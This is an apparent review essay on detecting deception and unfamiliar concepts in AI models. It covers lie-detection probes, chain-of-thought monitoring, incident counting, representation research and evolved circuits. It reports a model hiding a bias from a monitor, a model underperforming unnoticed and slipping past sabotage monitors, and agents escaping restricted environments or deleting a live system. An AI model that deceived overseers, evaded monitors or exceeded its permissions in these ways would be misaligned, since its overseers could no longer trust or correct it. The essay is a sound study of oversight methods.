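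The researchers then trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer wrongly, and it scored 0.976 in the harder version of the role-play test. It also passed the bracket test and two others perfectly, as expected, since they had designed its training data with those tests in mind. But passing these three tests doesn't show that a probe detects truth. On another model, Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. Something the three tests don't check for must have caused the low score, and nobody has identified it.

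*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) explains 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. It recommends different probes for different kinds of deception. This seems sound for an organisation that knows which kind to expect, but to know that, the organisation must already have assumed something about the system's aims.

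### Who decides that a model was deceiving?

Even a probe with perfect training data needs test cases in which a model really was deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the cases they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategic deception, someone has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, but people want a detector because they don't know these things.

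Animals often mislead without intending to. An opossum that plays dead is following an instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining even when its owner is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner believes.

It is just as hard to tell a plan from a habit in models. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy, which decided on them. Training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could have been a plan to conceal the bias or just a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

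Researchers often try to get models to deceive by putting them in a story, but a model that is writing fiction may not be trying to fool anybody. In an example from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that everything was secure, but also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write such a prompt, it often named an AI safety researcher.

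Other prompts may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it gave up the role more easily. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was, in which case Gemini was mistaken, not lying.

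People who study animals can usually take their goals for granted, since most animals want to eat, mate and stay alive. They can then infer a good deal about an animal's beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are in doubt. A chatbot also does little except talk. Researchers can easily catch it contradicting itself, but that doesn't tell them which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues think agents that use tools may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say.

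### Models with a secret

Cooney and colleagues and *Telling FIBS* look for lies instead of strategic deception, which avoids the question of motive. Such detectors aren't meant to catch a model that misleads people with true statements. Their builders still need to know what the model believes, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this makes testing circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that are detectable somewhere.

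To address this, they trained 13 models whose chains of thought reveal what their answers deny, including the one that denied knowing the user's gender. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. On ordinary models prompted to lie, two kinds of probe and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. Those medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to keep a secret.

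*Telling FIBS* reports much better results from more complex probes and 163,016 training transcripts. Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply that is sometimes false. In the most impressive test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but researchers had trained only one to have it. With the chains of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 3 per cent of the true ones.

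The wording of the denials could not have given that probe the answer, so it must have used something internal. The labels still depend on the assumption that training gave one model a belief about its goal and not just a way of behaving. That model had also encountered the goal during training, which might have left traces unrelated to lying. Such traces are less likely to explain the result because the probe was trained on quite different falsehoods.

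A probe for deception relies on lies leaving similar traces inside a system. Smith and colleagues compare this with interrogation, which can work because people tend to be stressed when they lie. They also describe how lies could lack a common trace. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Opponents can see the pattern in its games, but the program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because it finds each one by searching through possible moves. A system could likewise deceive people without an internal feature for deception, and a probe trained on some of its deceptions might then miss the rest.

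The results in *Telling FIBS* suggest that today's models have some shared sign of falsehood. But the training transcripts are mostly artificial, and researchers chose the hidden goals. In another test, where agents carried out a side task that the user hadn't requested, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. Researchers had assigned those side tasks too. Nobody knows how well the probes would work on a system that had acquired an unfamiliar goal by itself.

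### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor can also search a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that it intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this can be far more effective than watching only actions and answers. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a language model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models with secrets, higher than any other detector. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers had chosen models whose secrets appeared in the chain of thought.

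*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by Tomek Korbak and researchers from several companies and institutes, recommends more work on monitoring models' written reasoning but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gives two reasons why a model's reasoning appears in its text. First, the network's design limits how many steps it can perform before it produces the next piece of text, so for a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does when multiplying long numbers on paper. Second, models have struggled to leave information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

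Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that if developers reward a model for its results and leave its reasoning alone, training gives the model no direct incentive to make that reasoning hide bad intentions. He says OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring the chain of thought to check whether its alignment training works. He also says the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning product from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning.

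Monitoring a model's chain of thought therefore assumes that harmful behaviour takes enough thought that the model has to write it down. Pachocki grants that a model may have bad tendencies that don't depend on its chain of thought, and these may not appear in it. The method also assumes that a bad intention is recognisable when written down. Pachocki describes how heavy training to achieve very hard objectives can teach a model whose thoughts seem well-meaning to bend those thoughts to suit the objective. A monitor searching for a stated intention to do harm might then find only a sincere-looking argument that the action was justified.

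Smith and colleagues point out a further problem with using the chain of thought to label test cases: any deception the model didn't put into words would be labeled honest. Researchers then could not tell whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception the model puts into words.

### Why the text is becoming less reliable

Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. First, models now reason between tool calls and exchanges of messages with people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it. Third, they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

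OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on evaluations unnoticed, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and it found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond monitoring their chain of thought.

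OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That result alone could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80 per cent of cases, it raised 80 flags. A model that received 40 flags could have misbehaved 50 times under an equally good monitor, or 100 times under one that caught only 40 per cent. A lower count is therefore less reassuring when the model is also harder to monitor, though OpenAI has other evidence of better alignment, including tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope.

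A change in network design could weaken the method further. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used "looped" transformers in Astra, which pass data through some of the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between words. The safety experts it interviewed worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow how a model reasons. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Pachocki doesn't include network design in his list of causes, and he hopes that research can make chains of thought easier to monitor again. He also proposes combining them with monitors trained on the network's internals, which would bring back the problem of labelling examples.

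### Counting incidents in public

People outside the companies cannot see a model's activations and often cannot see its full chain of thought. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, relies on conversations that users have published. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes the method as searching shared logs for evidence of scheming, deception or other concerning behaviour. The Observatory counted 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026.

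That definition combines very different judgements. "Scheming" attributes a plan to the system, so anyone who applies the word to a transcript faces all the difficulties Smith and colleagues describe, usually without being able to rerun the conversation. A reader can call a transcript "concerning" without any theory of the system's mind, but that judgement depends on what worries the reader.

The count comes to just under four incidents per thousand transcripts, but this is not an estimate of how often AI systems misbehave. People are more likely to publish a conversation in which something strange happened, which raises the figure. Some incidents may be role-play that isn't evident from the published extract. But the count also omits conversations that nobody shared, and people who were successfully deceived have no reason to share theirs. The figure could therefore be too high or too low.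 Repeated counts might still reveal a trend if people's sharing habits and the search method stayed the same.

Much of the relevant evidence never appears in public conversations. Bollinger and colleagues note that many of the most informative records, such as companies' internal logs, are private, and that outsiders can see even less of systems that run entirely on their owners' machines. They cite a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system. This caused a 13-hour outage, though the agent hadn't deceived anyone. They also describe how people gradually stop checking a useful agent and leave it decisions they never meant to delegate. A monitor would have to watch how people use the agent to notice this.

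The interviewed experts recommended looking for two signs in a system's output: doing far more than a task requires, and using great sophistication for a trivial objective. Both checks are sensible and need no access to the system's internals, but they presuppose that the observer knows the objective. Great effort towards a seemingly trivial objective may instead mean that the observer has misidentified it.

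### A test for human-like thinking

Most of these detectors rest on unstated assumptions about the mind. Jilk (2021) makes such assumptions explicit in *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems*, which proposes testing how closely a system's abilities match those of people. The system receives questions as images of a page, which can include sketches and ambiguities, and answers in text. Neither the system nor its designers may have seen the questions before. People should score between 75 and 90 per cent on average on an open-ended question, so that it requires some thought but no expertise. Testers first estimate how likely the system is to match human abilities, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent for a promising one, and revise that estimate after each new set of questions.

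Jilk wants the test to warn of systems that people could not control. He argues that humans are the only available model of such a system, and that a system lacking a major human ability would have a blind spot that people would find and exploit. He concedes that an uncontrollable system might have nothing like human cognition, and says that such systems are outside the scope of his protocol.

It is a large concession, because the argument about blind spots is weak. Knowing of a position that Stockfish misjudges doesn't enable people to beat it in an ordinary game. A blind spot is useful only if it matters in the actual contest and people find it in time. Pachocki disagrees with Jilk, writing that an AI can be very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. Recent events favour Pachocki. In 2021 Jilk wrote that no existing system seemed capable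 of escaping human control, but *Telling FIBS* opens with incidents from 2026 in which agents broke out of their restricted environments and hacked companies and governments. These escapes were not permanent, but they did not require a system with every human ability.

### Too much intention and too little competence

Monitors that rely on a human picture of the mind can raise false alarms as well as miss real deception. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn human language. They argue that the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes. Their warning applies to the false assurance to the President, which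 looks like a calculated lie if one overlooks the stage directions. It applies even more to collections of striking transcripts, because even a large collection is still anecdotal evidence.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of the opposite error, which they call anthropocentric bias. One form is to conclude that a system lacks an ability because it failed a task, when something incidental to the task caused the failure. Jilk's protocol is open to this error, since a system that reads images poorly could fail questions it would easily answer as text. The other form is to decide that a system isn't really competent because it succeeds by a method unlike the human one.

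For a monitor, the first error mainly produces false alarms and the second produces misses. Correcting one can make the other worse. If researchers heed Summerfield and colleagues and refuse to call a model deceptive until they find evidence that it reasoned about what its victim believed, they will stop accusing models that are only playing a part or repeating a habit. But they may also clear a system that reliably misleads people without such reasoning, even though the people it misleads are no better off.

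## Could an AI think in concepts that humans lack?

The detectors described so far are built to find things that people already have words for, such as lying. A model might also rely on distinctions that no human has drawn, or could draw. Pierucci and colleagues call these "xeno-representations" and want researchers to start looking for them. They don't claim to have found one, and their examples are hypothetical.

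### What is left after the familiar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues write M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own, such as refusal, location or sentiment. The remainder is

X = M \ H,

the model's distinctions with no adequate human counterpart. Human concepts that the model lacks fall outside the scheme.

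A new idea can be strange without being a concept that humans lack. People can understand a mermaid because they know what a woman and a fish are. Pierucci and colleagues contrast this with whatever lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. We can place affection, indifference and dislike between love and hate, but we don't know what to place between love and a theorem. A model represents both as lists of numbers, and any two such lists have a midpoint. If love were (2, 6) and the theorem (4, 0), the midpoint would be (3, 3). This midpoint matters only if the model uses it, for instance if pushing the activations towards it changes the model's writing in a consistent way.

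An AI model might have a single internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that seems about to resolve and doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person would say that each involves an expectation that is later revised, but the feature might represent something more exact that this description only approximates.

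It is unclear how rough a translation can be and still count as adequate, and the size of X depends on the answer. Russian speakers have to choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue, while English speakers can just say "blue". English speakers can still see and describe the difference, so lacking a word is not the same as lacking a concept. Pierucci and colleagues blur this distinction. Their first example of a xeno-representation makes distant words in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling, and they say that it "can still be completely described in human terms". By their definition, it should then be in H. X may be nearly empty if any complete description counts as a concept, and it could be large if only familiar ideas count, though someone could then explain much of it quickly.

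### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that the possible distinctions in a model outnumber the possible descriptions. They treat a property of a model's internal state as the set of states that have it. For example, a network with two units, each either on or off, has four possible states. A property can include or exclude each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties. Some are easy to describe, such as "the first unit is on" or "exactly one unit is on".

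A network of ten units has 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties, a number with 309 digits. But there are only about 10^143 strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and most of them are gibberish. So almost none of the network's properties can be described in 100 characters.

If we idealise the set of states as infinite, some properties have no finite description, however long. All finite descriptions can go into one numbered list, but no numbered list can include every property. Given any numbered list of properties, we can construct one that is missing from it by including the first state exactly when the first property excludes it, the second state exactly when the second property excludes it, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state.

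The counting argument doesn't show that any model contains a xeno-representation, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. It applies just as well to a network that has learned nothing. Most of the properties it counts are arbitrary collections of states that make no difference to the network, whereas a representation must track something consistently and affect what the model computes.

The infinite version is also weak because no trained network could use a property that has no finite description. A trained network is itself a finite list of numbers with a procedure for using them. If it uses a distinction, that distinction affects its later computation, so we can describe it by that effect, as in "the states from which this network goes on to refuse". The finite version raises the more realistic worry that a network could use distinctions whose shortest informative description is too long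 for anyone to follow. How many of these a network has depends on its training, so we can't determine it by counting.

### Finding what one looks for

Researchers have found patterns inside neural networks for refusal, sentiment, places and many other familiar things. Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of unfamiliar concepts among these findings to a question attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why nobody has seen any aliens in such a large universe. They answer that researchers have mostly looked for human concepts. Probes need labelled examples, and other methods start from a trait that someone has described in ordinary language. Even when researchers use no labels, they usually judge a method by whether people can name what it finds.

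This is a good explanation of why there would be little evidence of xeno-representations even if they were common, but it isn't evidence that they are common. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so the results may show mostly familiar concepts because most of the concepts in the models are familiar.

To reduce the bias, Pierucci and colleagues propose locating a representation before trying to understand it. Researchers would look for a pattern in the activations that recurs across many inputs, then change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes in a consistent way. They would also make random changes of the same size for comparison, since any large enough disturbance affects the output. A candidate for X is a pattern that researchers can find and manipulate reliably, while their attempts to describe it fail or keep producing conflicting descriptions.

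Changing the pattern is essential because networks contain information that they don't use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of someone throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. With the right equipment, an observer might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

Millière and Buckner also explain why a familiar label can mislead. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether one understands other people's false beliefs, but small changes to the stories made it do much worse. Psychologists can learn about children from this test because they already make assumptions about how children solve it, and those assumptions may not hold for a model. Some probes tracked something that only coincided with lying in the researchers' examples,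 and a feature labelled "deception" might do the same. It might track a distinction nobody has drawn, in which case a monitor could already be using that distinction under a familiar name.

Researchers' failure to describe a pattern is the weakest part of the evidence, because they may just not have worked it out yet, as with image classifiers before Ilyas and colleagues studied them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a pattern that seems to be a concept humans lack could later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. Researchers could therefore show that a pattern matters and that nobody understands it yet, but they couldn't show that humans will never understand it.

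### Reading a network without labels

Some methods don't require researchers to choose a concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations h as a combination of a few features from a large stock:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e.

Each d is the direction of one feature, and the a in front of it is how active that feature is, which for most features is 0. The last term, e, is what the features fail to reproduce. People then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it. Pierucci and colleagues cite Menon and colleagues, who found in experiments on artificial languages that features with a clear interpretation can have little effect on what the model computes. The features they found also depended heavily on how they trained the autoencoder, so a feature that nobody can name may be a product of the method.

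A natural-language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a written description, then tries to rebuild them from that description. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description has preserved. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described another approach, which finds patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. They call the set of these patterns the "J-space".

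Pierucci and colleagues don't estimate how much of a model's activity these methods leave unexplained, and such a figure would be hard to interpret. Suppose a sparse autoencoder reproduces 90 per cent of the variation in a model's activations. The other 10 per cent could be noise, familiar concepts that the autoencoder had too few features to represent, or a weak signal that determines whether the model obeys an instruction. Some of the features that account for the 90 per cent may also be ones that people have no name for.

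The natural-language autoencoder comes closer to measuring X, because it tests how much a verbal description leaves out. But it could reconstruct the activations poorly just because the description was too short. It could also reconstruct them accurately by relying on details of wording that mean nothing to a human reader. The J-space approach finds only what tends to come out as words. It can reveal something that a model represents but leaves out of its output, which is useful for monitoring, but people could usually already understand what it reveals.

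### Why different minds might share concepts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1985 that we would be able to understand intelligent aliens. Every problem solver has limited time, space and materials, so he expected aliens to arrive at many of the same ideas as us, such as arithmetic. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed, gives a related reason to expect shared concepts. To predict where a thrown ball will land, one needs to know its position, speed and spin, but hardly anything about its individual atoms. Treating the ball as one object therefore helps any predictor, whether a person or a neural network.

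*If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans* (Szocik and Abylkasymova, 2022) argues that a more advanced alien might not even notice that humans are intelligent. According to the paper, human intelligence evolved to compensate for our lack of natural weapons and defences. A creature with a different history might use its intelligence for other purposes and never develop anything like our science. Szocik and Abylkasymova grant that there are strong arguments that physical laws push every intelligence towards similar ways of solving problems. Their point about history has less force for a language model than for an alien, because a language model learns from human writing.

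Later training could still move a model away from human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that could communicate in human language were then trained only to succeed at a shared task. The agents could still use one another's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints. This change in language isn't yet evidence that their concepts changed, because an unreadable message, such as one in cipher, can express ordinary ideas.

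Researchers can look for shared concepts more directly by comparing networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They had found that as vision models and language models became more capable, they represented pictures and their captions more similarly.

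Part of that similarity came from how researchers measured it, according to Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With some common measures, networks that have longer lists of activations look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks offer more chances of a lucky one. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the data, so that a picture of a dog might end up with a caption about a bridge, and recorded how high the scores went by chance. If s is the real score, 1 is the maximum and τ is a level that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

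(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images with text. For one measure of overall geometry, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A second measure is the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, regardless of distance. Two unrelated models of any size would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours, because ten is about 1 per cent of the other 1,023 items. For this measure the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

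*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the idea that the agreement is only local. It argues that earlier comparisons changed both the scale and the kind of agreement measured, because the local measures compared relations between items and the global ones compared exact geometry. It reports that agreement about relations remains after correction at both scales and generally increases with capability. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the possible kinds of agreement in a partial order from weaker to stronger. They find that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it, the overlap between neighbours, is near the weak end.

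None of these studies compares models with people. Two networks could share a distinction that no human has, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, and these measures would still count it as agreement. The networks also learned from pictures that people chose and text that people wrote. Two models could therefore agree because both learned from human data, which would be no reason to expect agreement from a system that learned from something else.

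The universal representation hypothesis, which Pierucci and colleagues mention, is that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match responses in human brains. If so, researchers should look for concepts that humans lack mainly among the features peculiar to one model. But a feature can match brain activity without corresponding to a concept that anyone can state. For example, people can often tell two odours apart without being able to name either. One network that learned from the structure of molecules produced a map of odours that also predicts how distantly related species respond to them, so the map captures something that animals share, even though human languages describe it poorly.

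### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games, so it is a better test of Minsky's expectation than a language model. The Decoder describes a study in which McGrath and colleagues used about 100,000 human games to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. During training, AlphaZero first learned the values of the pieces, then quickly learned a great deal about openings. So it developed some human concepts by itself. The study couldn't show how many non-human concepts it had, because the researchers were looking for human ones.

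In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and searched for directions in its activations that consistently separated the two. They kept a direction only if it seemed new and teachable. It counted as new if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, and as teachable if another network, after training on positions that illustrated the concept, chose better moves in fresh positions of the same kind.

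Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried some new positions. Their scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but the smallest gain may be only one more position solved correctly. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The journal version, by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), calls the study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right.

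These concepts were new to people, but people could learn them, so they aren't xeno-representations in the strong sense. Schut and colleagues also use the letters M and H, but they treat the part of M outside H as at least partly learnable by humans. Their method could easily have missed concepts that humans can't learn, because they discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another network.

Still, the study is encouraging, because people may be able to learn what an unnamed pattern means from examples before anyone can put it into words. Chess makes this unusually easy, since the players knew the aim of the game and the researchers could check their answers against the moves of a program that plays better than any human. Someone studying an unnamed pattern in a model that gives legal or medical advice may have no reliable answers to check against.

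### What ants could ask for

In the worst case, people could not learn an AI's concepts even from examples. Nobody can give an example of an idea that humans are unable to have, so Conitzer uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve their interests, and writes short memoirs in the voices of seven of these humans.

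The first human builds bridges for the ants and spears anteaters, jobs that ants can understand. When a disease strikes, the humans don't know what to do, because their work for the ants never led them to study disease. In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom and find killing anteaters deeply satisfying, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies to kill them. People could have foreseen the mistake in stories about AI that turns everything into paperclips, but the ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain a farm to them afterwards.

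In later memoirs, humans face restrictions that resemble proposals for controlling AI. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain an infection to them. Humans who may act only in ways that ants recognise can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but may not develop an antifungal drug. A rule strict enough to exclude anteater farms also excludes the most useful help. In another memoir, the anthill is sacred and nobody may alter it, so the humans fill Mars with laboratories to protect it. In the last, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since ants who understood physics would no longer be much like ants.

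Conitzer suggests that much of today's alignment research is still useful for AI that is less far above us than we are above ants. The comparison with ants may also be too pessimistic, because people can teach each other and invent mathematics. Conitzer considers the possibility that people could eventually understand everything important, but sees no grounds for being confident of it. He mentions quantum physics, which people still don't grasp intuitively after a century. But physicists can calculate with it and test the results. If an AI's concepts were like that, people could use them in a monitor without understanding them intuitively.

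The ants are worse off, because they can't represent an anteater farm at all and so could never write a criterion for detecting one. But they could notice a sudden rise in ant deaths, which would be a reason for alarm whether a farm or a fungus had caused it. A monitor can therefore look for harm that its builders understand, even if they can't explain how it comes about. The ants' alarm would go off only after many of them had died, though, and they still wouldn't know whether to stop the humans or let them keep fighting the fungus.

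## Has intelligence already appeared in forms its designers did not expect?

Conitzer's ants are imaginary, but researchers have built real systems that worked in ways they had not thought of, or that turned out to be a different kind of system from the one they had planned for. The oldest are circuits with a few dozen parts, which are barely intelligent, if at all. They are still good test cases because researchers could take them apart, find the assumption that had failed, and ask whether a check based on it would have caught the problem.

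### Parts connected to nothing

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used artificial evolution to design a circuit. This method starts from random designs and repeatedly copies, mixes and alters the best of them. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire, and limited the design to a 10-by-10 corner of it. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

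The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the design by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. High-scoring designs had more offspring. Thompson ran this for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks, and the final circuit made no errors that he could see.

Many people had thought this impossible. Engineers would normally time the tones with a clock or components outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while the waves the circuit had to time lasted about 100,000 times longer.

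Designers treat a chip like this as a set of logic gates that output either 0 or 1 and affect each other only through wires. Neither assumption held for Thompson's circuit. Partway through the experiment, its output had shapes that he said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer", because the transistors were not simply switching on and off. Thompson traced every wired path that led to the output and removed the cells without one from his diagram, which left about half of the circuit's cells and wires. He then froze one cell at a time at a constant value, and kept it frozen if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells turned out to be necessary, but some of them had no wired path to the output. One of these sent its computed output to no other cell, yet freezing it severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power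 supply or electromagnetic fields.

An inspector who trusted the wiring diagram would have dismissed those cells as irrelevant. Freezing them worked better because it didn't require a theory of how one cell influences another. But freezing certain cells lowered the score by too little for the automatic test to detect, even though the losses added up, and Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch stray pulses.

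Testing the circuit under normal conditions would also not have revealed how fragile it was. It had evolved within a 10-degree temperature range, and it began to make mistakes when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Neither result surprised him, because he knew that the circuit could keep time only by relying on physical properties of the silicon, which vary with temperature and from place to place.

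### The oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a failure involving the boundary between a system and its surroundings. Layzell had used an evolutionary algorithm to connect ten transistors through programmable switches. He wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, that would run at 25 kHz without the capacitors engineers would use to set the frequency. Because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, he also had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started.

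Some circuits then scored well without oscillating steadily. They had apparently picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds each measurement took, long enough to earn a good score.

Layzell assumed in his scoring that a steady output frequency must come from the circuit, so the scoring could not distinguish an oscillator from a radio. An oscilloscope could, because it showed a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. But in earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Other oscillators worked until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. A circuit diagram would include neither the oscilloscope nor the soldering iron, and a simulation would omit them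 unless its author had thought of them, a point Bird and Layzell make about simulations in general. Layzell built a simulation that included all the stray electrical effects he expected, but the simulated oscillators did not oscillate.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes of this sort from researchers who evolve programs, simulated creatures and robots. It sorts them into four groups: scores that failed to capture what the researcher wanted, bugs that evolution exposed and exploited, solutions better than anyone had hoped for, and results that resembled something in nature. The radio would belong in the first group. A check that uses the same score as the evolutionary process will approve every design in that group, because each one did score highly by that measure.

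### Predictors instead of maximisers

Early writers on AI safety mostly pictured an advanced AI as an agent with one final goal, such as making paperclips. The first widely capable systems were language models, which had learned to predict text. In the essay "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that familiar categories such as agent and tool fit these models badly. Janus proposed thinking of such a model as a simulator that can produce many characters, and compared it to the laws of physics, which govern what people do without sharing their goals. A good enough predictor could portray a character with any goal.

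The older picture tied general ability too closely to a single goal. A model that has only learned to predict text can explain chemistry in one document and argue for a flat earth in another, and its goal isn't obvious in either. Suppose someone tests such a model in many situations, looking for one outcome it always steers towards. They would probably find none and might conclude that the model was safe, even though one of the characters it rarely plays could still give dangerous advice.

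Defenders of the older picture reply that it was about where AI development ends up. Yudkowsky argued this in 2025 in response to Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on those experiments, reproduces his remarks. He compared current language models to someone who has memorised a million routes through a town. He expects much more capable systems to be like someone with a map, with knowledge of the world, planning and preferences clearly separated. He would be surprised if abilities and values were still as mixed together in a superintelligence as they are in today's models.

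That may be right, but it makes the older theory hard to test. If the theory describes only the final stage, no present system could be evidence against it, and it gives little guidance to someone monitoring a present system.

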